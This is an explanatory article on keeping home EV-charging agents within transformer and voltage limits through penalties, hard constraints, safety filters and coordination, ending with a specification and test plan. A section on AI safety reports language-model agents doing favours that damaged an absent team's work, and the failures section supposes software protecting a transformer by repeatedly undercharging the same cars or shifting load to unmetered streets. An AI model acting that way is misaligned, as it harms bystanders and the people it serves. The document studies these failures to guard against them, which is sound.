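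For car charging, the fallback must also leave drivers with enough energy. If all ten cars in the ten-home example lost contact and fell back to 1.5 kW, each would have only 12 of the 14 kWh it needs by 06:00. A fallback of 2.4 kW, the same as under the capacity subscription, would charge every car without overloading the transformer.

Germany's minimum of 4.2 kW is too high to serve this purpose on such a small transformer. A home without a working control device is a greater risk, because its charger continues at full power. If an agent loses contact after receiving an order to reduce power, the cautious choice is to stay at 4.2 kW until the operator lifts the order. Charging then takes longer, but the car can still charge.

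Agents also need to recover properly when the connection returns. If thousands of them raised their power at the same second, they would cause the kind of sudden jump that Britain's random delay spreads out. Some devices may not recover at all. In August 2025, SA Power Networks tested an emergency function that switches off rooftop solar at 65,000 sites. Of the sites that disconnected, 0.6% failed to reconnect, possibly as many as 390 homes and businesses. The network was safe, but the owners of those sites lost solar power until installers and equipment suppliers restored their systems.

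## Building the limits into the agent: penalties, hard constraints and safety filters

When a network operator limits each home's power, the agents in those homes don't need data about the transformer. Most streets have no such limit, but developers can build the transformer's limit into the scheduling software. They can add a penalty for overloading the transformer to the agent's objective, forbid overloads with a hard constraint, or use a safety filter to correct unsafe decisions before they reach the charger.

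The ten-home example can show the difference if prices lead all the cars to charge at the same time. Suppose electricity costs 15 cents per kWh from 22:00 to midnight, 12 cents until 02:00, 10 cents until 04:00 and 20 cents until 06:00, and each charger can run at any power up to 7 kW. If each of the ten agents minimizes its own bill, all the cars charge from 02:00 to 04:00. The transformer then carries 76 kW, and charging the cars costs $14.00 in total.

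### A penalty that is too low

With a penalty of $w$ cents for each kWh above the rating, the street's objective becomes

$$\min_x \sum_t \Big( p_t \sum_i x_{i,t} + w\,[L_t - 30]_+ \Big)\,\Delta$$

where $[L_t - 30]_+$ is the load above 30 kW, or zero if there is none. The table shows the cheapest schedule for three penalties.

| Penalty per kWh of overload | 22:00–00:00 | 00:00–02:00 | 02:00–04:00 | 04:00–06:00 | Electricity for the cars |
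|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 6 kW | 6 kW | 76 kW | 6 kW | $14.00 |
| 3 cents | 6 kW | 30 kW | 52 kW | 6 kW | $14.96 |
| 6 cents | 28 kW | 30 kW | 30 kW | 6 kW | $17.16 |

A 1-cent penalty changes nothing, because moving a kWh to the next-cheapest period adds 2 cents to the electricity cost and avoids only 1 cent of penalty. At 3 cents, the cars use the spare capacity between midnight and 02:00 but still don't charge before midnight, when electricity costs 5 cents more. The overload disappears only when the penalty exceeds 5 cents.

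A penalty weight that works on one night can fail on another. If strong wind lowers the price at 02:00 to 2 cents, moving a kWh to another time costs at least 10 cents, so a penalty of 6 cents does not reduce the 76 kW load. The penalty is therefore least effective when the price incentive to charge at the same time is strongest.

Some designs penalize the square of the overload instead. A small overload then costs almost nothing, so some overload always remains. With a penalty of half a cent per hour for each squared kilowatt of overload, the load on an ordinary night would be 33 kW after midnight and 35 kW after 02:00.

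For a learning agent, the right penalty weight also depends on the other goals in its reward. In *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to control 20 simulated charging points behind a 42 kW transformer. When they kept the weight on overload at 10 and raised the weight on poorly charged cars from 5 to 50, the share of days with an overload rose from 4% to 27%. An overload weight of 2,000 almost eliminated overloads, but the cars received 92 kWh a day instead of 118. Each setting had only two training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

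One remedy is to let the software tune the weights, raising the weight on overload for as long as overloads occur in training. After longer training, the transformer was overloaded on 0.6% of test days, compared with 49% under a simple rule that charges cars in turn. In a simulated district with 600 charging points, the figures were 0.4% and 77%. But early in training the agent caused more overload on the 42 kW transformer than the simple rule did, so a developer would have to train it in simulation before deploying it.

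### The transformer limit and its price

As a hard constraint, the transformer's rating has no weight to tune:

$$\min_x \sum_t p_t \sum_i x_{i,t}\,\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_t + \sum_i x_{i,t} \le 30, \quad \sum_t x_{i,t}\,\Delta = 14, \quad 0 \le x_{i,t} \le 7$$

The headroom of 24 kW allows 48 kWh of charging in each two-hour period. The cars take 48 kWh in each of the two cheapest periods and the remaining 44 kWh before midnight. If they share equally, each draws 2.2 kW from 22:00 to midnight and 2.4 kW from midnight to 04:00. The electricity costs $17.16, about 32 cents more per home than without the limit. On the windy night the bill falls, but the load stays at 30 kW.

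Solving the problem also gives a multiplier $\mu_t$ for each period, the amount the street would save if the transformer could carry one more kWh. An extra kWh of room after 02:00 would let the cars buy it for 10 cents instead of 15, so the multiplier is 5 cents. Between midnight and 02:00 it is 3 cents. Before midnight the transformer has room to spare, so extra capacity is worth nothing. In every period when the cars charge,

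$$p_t + \mu_t = 15$$

The multiplier acts as a local price for capacity. If homes paid it on top of the electricity price, nobody could save money by moving demand into a crowded period. The payments would total $3.84 a night, which the network operator could return equally to the ten homes. Based on the multipliers, one more kilowatt of capacity would save 16 cents a night, or about $58 a year if every night were like this one. The operator can compare that saving with the cost of a larger transformer.

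A learning agent's self-tuned weight resembles such a price but is harder to interpret. Any penalty above 5 cents produces the same schedule, so a weight of 50 does not mean that capacity is worth 50 cents. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues explain that when the software allows no overload, the accumulated part of the weight can rise but never fall. Its final level therefore partly reflects mistakes from early in training.

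A hard constraint needs a rule for nights when it conflicts with what drivers want. The Alberta software put drivers' deadlines first, so its limit was only a strong preference. To enforce a hard limit on such nights, the software must deliver less energy than drivers want.

### Correcting a learned policy

A filter leaves the policy as it is and checks what it proposes. If the policy wants car $i$ to draw $u_i$ kilowatts, the filter finds the nearest safe combination:

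$$\min_x \sum_i (x_i - u_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le H_t, \quad 0 \le x_i \le 7$$

where $H_t$ is the headroom at that moment. Suppose five cars are plugged in and the policy proposes 7, 7, 7, 5 and 2 kW, which is 4 kW more than the headroom of 24. The nearest safe combination takes 0.8 kW from each car. The car that asked for 2 kW loses 40% of its power, while those that asked for 7 kW lose 11%. A filter that reduces all requests by the same percentage would take 14% from each.

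Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested a proportional filter that removed all overload in the simulation, with the learned policy delivering only 0.035% less energy. The simple turn-taking rule with the same filter also caused no overload and delivered 1.9% less energy. It followed the charging company's purchased power schedule more closely than the fully trained agent did without a filter, but left the cars slightly less full. Since the filter could make either controller safe, learning mainly improved the service to drivers.

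A filter that considers only the present can protect the transformer and still fail the drivers. If the policy waits until 02:00 and then asks for 7 kW for every car, the filter allows each of them 2.4 kW. By 06:00 they have 9.6 kWh instead of 14. To prevent this, the filter must also check that the energy $E_{i,t}$ each car still needs will fit into the remaining time:

$$\sum_i E_{i,t} \le 24\,(T - t)$$

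where $T - t$ is the number of hours until 06:00. For 140 kWh, charging must start by 00:10, and the filter has to start it if the policy does not. The cars are then full on time, but the electricity costs $19.68, because the late start pushes some of the charging into the most expensive hours.

On a larger grid, a filter may have to simulate the effect of an action before allowing it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) found that learned policies alone were brittle under stress, while controllers designed only for safety were too cautious. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) builds a similar correction into policies for devices that transfer power between local lines. Its guarantees are probabilistic, so they do not rule out every violation.

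### Agents that cannot see the total

An agent in one home usually has data only from its own meter. Even if all ten agents had data showing that the transformer had 24 kW free, each could calculate that its own 7 kW would fit, although together they would draw 70 kW. A penalty or constraint on total load therefore requires a coordinator, or a signal that partly replaces one.

The coordinator can announce a capacity price for each period, collect the homes' plans and raise the price wherever total planned use is too high. In the example, the correct capacity prices are 0, 3 and 5 cents. But electricity then costs 15 cents in all three periods, so identical agents could still crowd into one of them, as in Hirth's equilibrium.

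A method called ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers) avoids this by exchanging suggested schedules as well as prices. In each round, home $h$ minimizes

$$\alpha \cdot \text{bill}_h + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_t \big( L_{h,t} - \hat L_{h,t} + u_{h,t} \big)^2$$

where $L_{h,t}$ is its own plan, $\hat L_{h,t}$ is the load the coordinator suggests, and $u_{h,t}$ adds up their past disagreements. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\rho$ set the importance of the bill and of agreement. The squared term makes a home move part of its load instead of all of it.

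*Distributed Load Scheduling in Residential Neighborhoods* (Jeddi, Mishra and Ledwich, 2020) tested this on five simulated homes with limits on the lines between them. The homes and the network operator agreed after about 50 rounds. The peak fell from 2.3 to 1.6 times the average load, and bills fell by 3% to 5%. Each home revealed its planned hourly load but not which appliances it would run. The simulation assumed perfect forecasts, full participation and no lost messages, so it does not show how well the method works with a poor connection.

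Jeddi and colleagues also compared two ways of rewarding the homes. When every home got the same adjusted price, a home that changed nothing between 01:00 and 08:00 still benefited from its neighbour's changes. Individual prices fixed this by rewarding each home only for its own changes, but typical savings fell from 10–12% of the bill to 1–3%, which could make it harder to persuade households to join.

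Valogianni, Ketter and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Electric Vehicle Charging Coordination*, make each car's price depend on its own charging speed:

$$P_t(r) = P_{0,t} + \alpha_t\, r$$

where $r$ is the charging power. Charging fast costs more per kWh, so an agent spreads its demand without knowing anything about its neighbours. The grid manager watches total demand and adjusts $\alpha_t$ until demand comes close to the desired pattern. In the ten-home example, a surcharge of 1 cent for each kilowatt brings the peak down to 41 kW, and 3.3 cents brings it just under 30 kW. In simulations, Valogianni and colleagues found lower peaks and steadier demand than with the pricing methods they used for comparison. A drawback is that a driver in a hurry pays the surcharge even when the neighbours are away and the transformer is nearly idle.

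Assigned slots require the least communication. If three cars may charge in each of the first three periods and one in the last, no agent needs a live signal. But charging a car costs $2.80 in the last slot and $1.40 in the cheapest, so the slots should rotate among the cars.

The next table compares the methods. Costs are for electricity only, without penalties or surcharges.

| Method | Highest load | Electricity for the cars | Information about the neighbours |
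|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 76 kW | $14.00 | None |
| Penalty of 3 cents | 52 kW | $14.96 | Total load, including the other agents' plans |
| Hard constraint | 30 kW | $17.16 | Every car's energy need and deadline, and a forecast of other load |
| Filter with deadline check | 30 kW | $19.68 | Every car's proposed power and remaining need, and current load |
| Price that rises with speed | 30 kW | $18.23 | None for the agents; total load for the grid manager |
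| Assigned slots | 27 kW | $18.34 | None for the agents; which homes share the transformer for whoever assigns the slots |

Exchanging prices and schedules can bring the cost close to the $17.16 achieved with the hard constraint, if the rounds converge. On this night, slots cost only 7% more than the best schedule, so a supplier might reasonably prefer them to a system that needs dozens of messages.

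### A choice of deadlines in New York

The OptimizEV pilot tried to coordinate real drivers. According to *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging*, 34 drivers in Tompkins County, New York, told an app how much energy they wanted and chose a deadline. The discount depended on the slack, the time left over after charging at full speed:

$$s = d - \frac{E}{R}$$

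where $d$ is the number of hours until the deadline, $E$ is the energy and $R$ is the car's maximum power. The discount rose steadily to 4.3 cents per kWh at ten hours of slack. A driver in the ten-home example who plugs in at 22:00 and accepts 06:00 offers six hours of slack and would save 36 cents. This gives drivers a reason to state their true deadline. In an earlier project without such a discount, they typically gave departure times several hours too early.

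Every minute, the software rescheduled the cars to minimize the sum of the squares of the total load over the next 24 hours. This objective penalizes high load without setting a fixed limit, and it worked well over 15 months of managed charging. On the median day, the cars did not raise the peak, while in a simulation without management, the same cars raised it by 6%. The load exceeded the old peak by 20 kW or more for about 20 minutes in total, compared with about 40 hours in the simulation. A simulated time-of-use tariff produced new peaks at midnight.

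Drivers chose managed charging in about 60% of sessions. The share was about 10% when they had less than an hour to spare and about 80% when they had 7 to 18 hours. The opt-outs were spread over the day, so they did less harm than you would expect from their number.

The cars and their charging were real, but the researchers estimated the street's other load by scaling one day's load from a larger circuit down to about 60 homes. They used this fixed profile throughout. The results show that drivers will offer flexibility and that software can use it, but the researchers did not measure the load on a shared transformer.

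### Learning agents and voltage

Voltage is harder to limit than transformer load because it depends on each building's position on the line. *GridLearn* (Pigott, Crozier and colleagues, 2021) gave 96 of 192 simulated buildings learning agents that controlled solar inverters, batteries and stored heat. Each agent's reward fell with the square of the difference between the local voltage and its nominal level. The agents shared no data and had no model of the network.

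Voltage readings more than 4% above nominal fell by 34%, from 812 to 532, but readings more than 3% below nominal fell by only 2%. The agents sometimes made the voltage at some points higher than it would have been under fixed rules. They had all learned similar strategies, and Pigott and colleagues think they probably learned to respond weakly as a result, to avoid overcorrecting together. A local penalty can evidently reduce the most common problem without communication, but it cannot guarantee that voltage stays within a limit.

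More recent work adds explicit constraints. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*, trained agents for four charging stations with ten chargers each. Each agent had data from its own connection point and the adjacent ones. During training, a multiplier rose when the stations broke their limits.

| Training method | Average voltage violation (% of nominal) | Unmet demand per car | Daily energy cost |
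|---|---|---|---|
| With multiplier | 0.42 | 0.58 kWh | $133.50 |
| MAPPO | 0.61 | 0.76 kWh | $140.60 |
| MATD3 | 0.78 | 0.88 kWh | $144.20 |
| MASAC | 0.93 | 1.12 kWh | $148.90 |

The last three rows are standard methods for training several agents together. Huang and colleagues report about 45% fewer violations, which matches the reduction relative to the average of these three methods. Relative to the best of them, the reduction is 31%. Some violations remained. The multiplier applied to a single sum of voltage violations and unmet charging, so an agent could accept a worse voltage in return for fuller cars, as it could under an ordinary penalty.

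### Rewards that include other people's options

Work on AI safety has looked for ways to protect others without listing every possible harm. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, let an agent finish its task and then added to its reward what others could expect to achieve from the state it left behind:

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward in the last step, $s'$ is the final state and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Each $V$ is one possibility for how well others can do from $s'$, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ determines how much weight the agent gives to how well others can do.

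Suppose moving a car's charging from 02:00 to midnight costs the owner 28 cents and spares a neighbour a loss worth 50 cents. With $\alpha_1$ and $\gamma$ set to 1, the agent moves the charging only if $\alpha_2$ is above 0.56, so $\alpha_2$ needs as much tuning as any other penalty weight. Alamdari and colleagues also propose versions that consider only the worst-off person, or that penalise harm without rewarding help. All versions assume that the other agents follow fixed policies, which poorly describes a street where ten agents adapt to one another.

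*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) illustrates the approach with a robot cook that leaves some milk in a shared kitchen for the next student. Unlike milk, grid headroom cannot be saved for later. An agent that leaves capacity unused at 02:00 helps only if a neighbour needs it at that hour, so it needs more information about its neighbours than the robot does.

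A newer approach measures whether other people can still influence what happens to them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calculates the mutual information $I(A;S)$ between a bystander's actions $A$ and the later state $S$, which is how much the actions reveal about that state. An assistant disempowers the bystander if this quantity is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

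When only three cars may charge at a time and nine have already booked the first three slots, the tenth can charge only from 04:00. If the owner had four free slots and no preference among them, their choice would carry two bits of information about when the car charges, but with one slot it carries none. The car is still full at 06:00, so a measure of delivered energy would show no harm, even though the owner could not choose when it charged.

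Yang and colleagues tested assistants that moved obstacles for one user in small gridworld simulations. A bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. These percentages depend on how the layouts were built, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same.

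Penalties for harm can also discourage language-model agents from helping one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one another that could damage the work of an absent team. Penalizing the harm cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed to tempt the agents, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier actions had caused worked better, and seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant a favour. For a charging agent, the equivalent would be a report that its schedule overloaded the transformer last night. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which develops a general side-effect penalty, warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested one.

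### How limits fail

A hard constraint depends on accurate data. If software assumes 6 kW of other load on a cold night when the homes use 10 kW, a schedule that should reach 30 kW reaches 34 kW. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested their learned policy on corrupted data, without the filter in place. The share of days with an overload rose from 0.6% to 22.6% when information from the charging points arrived 15 minutes late, and to 4.4% when the policy underestimated other load by 20%.

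Software can also measure the wrong quantity. The simulator in that study counted the power reaching the batteries, but a transformer also carries the charging losses. If 5% is lost on the way, delivering 24 kW to the batteries draws 25.3 kW from the grid, which brings the total in the ten-home example to 31.3 kW. The transformer's rating is also a simplification, because the harm from an overload depends on the transformer's temperature. A strict limit therefore sometimes wastes capacity.

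Averages hide both kinds of failure. A limit on the average load over the night would let all ten cars charge at once, and a limit on hourly energy is not much better. If ten cars each charge at 7 kW for 20 minutes and pause for 40, they use 23.3 kWh in the hour, less than the 24 kWh the headroom allows. But the load is 76 kW while they charge.

A limit can also shift the burden to drivers or streets that the software does not monitor. In the test with the 42 kW transformer, cars left with 98.5% of their expected charge on average, but 9% of them left with less than 95%. If the software has no target for individual cars, the easiest way to protect a transformer may be to repeatedly undercharge the same few cars. An aggregator can also move the burden to another street by shifting charging from a metered transformer to an unmetered one.

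Several aggregators can together overload a transformer even if each obeys its own limit. Suppose two aggregators each manage five of the ten cars, and both know that 24 kW is free. Each uses all of it, so the transformer carries 54 kW, which is 24 kW too much. If both then read a meter on the transformer and each cuts its power by the full 24 kW, all charging stops. At the next reading both start again, and the load oscillates as it did with the Dutch batteries.

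Fixed shares prevent this if they add up to the headroom. With a share of 12 kW, each aggregator can charge five cars overnight. But if one has eight cars and the other has two, the larger one needs to deliver 112 kWh and can deliver only 96. Shares proportional to the number of cars, 19.2 and 4.8 kW, would be enough for both.

### A specification for the ten homes

The specification below combines a hard constraint for planning with a filter that checks every command. The planning limit is 28.5 kW, 5% below the rating, and leaves 22.5 kW for the cars. On the night in the example, this margin adds 49 cents to the ten homes' electricity cost.

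| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Protected parties | All ten households, with or without a managed car; the network operator; drivers who need their car early; customers elsewhere on the grid |
| Quantities | Power through the transformer, including charging losses; voltage at the farthest home; energy delivered to each car |
| Load limit | 28.5 kW in every plan; above 30 kW for at most one minute if other load jumps unexpectedly |
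| Other limits | Voltage within the legal range; at least ten minutes for charging to rise from zero to the full headroom |
| Time scale | Meter readings every minute; a new schedule every five minutes, covering the time until the last departure |
| Several aggregators | One coordinator, whose allocated shares never exceed the headroom |
| Too little capacity | The load limit stands; all cars share the shortfall equally; drivers receive a warning as soon as the software detects it |
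| Fairness | The last place in the order rotates; the operator reports the lowest charge as well as the average |
| Fallback | Permission to draw power expires after five minutes; a charger without a new one draws at most 2.25 kW, which the coordinator reserves for it |

Ten chargers running at the 2.25 kW fallback stay within the 22.5 kW. A car that starts at 22:00 would be full shortly after 04:00 even if it lost contact immediately. An empty car that loses contact after about 23:45 would not reach 14 kWh by 06:00, so the coordinator should not leave all the charging until late at night.

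Tests should cover difficult nights as well as typical ones:

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| The price at 02:00 falls far below zero | The planned load stays at or below 28.5 kW |
| Other load is 10 kW instead of 6 | The limit holds and every car gets 14 kWh |
| Every car needs 22 kWh | The limit holds and every car gets 18 kWh |
| One driver demands 7 kW immediately | The other nine share 15.5 kW |
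| Meter data arrive 15 minutes late | The software detects the delay and uses the fallback |
| All chargers lose contact at 02:00 | Each draws at most 2.25 kW within five minutes |
| Two aggregators manage five cars each | Their combined load stays within the limit, without oscillation |

Each test should record the highest one-minute load and the lowest charge of any car. The software also needs a long trial on ordinary nights, because 300 nights without an overload would show, with 95% confidence, only that overloads occur on fewer than about 1% of nights. If a company installed the same software behind 10,000 transformers, a 1% failure rate would mean an average of 100 overloaded transformers a night.
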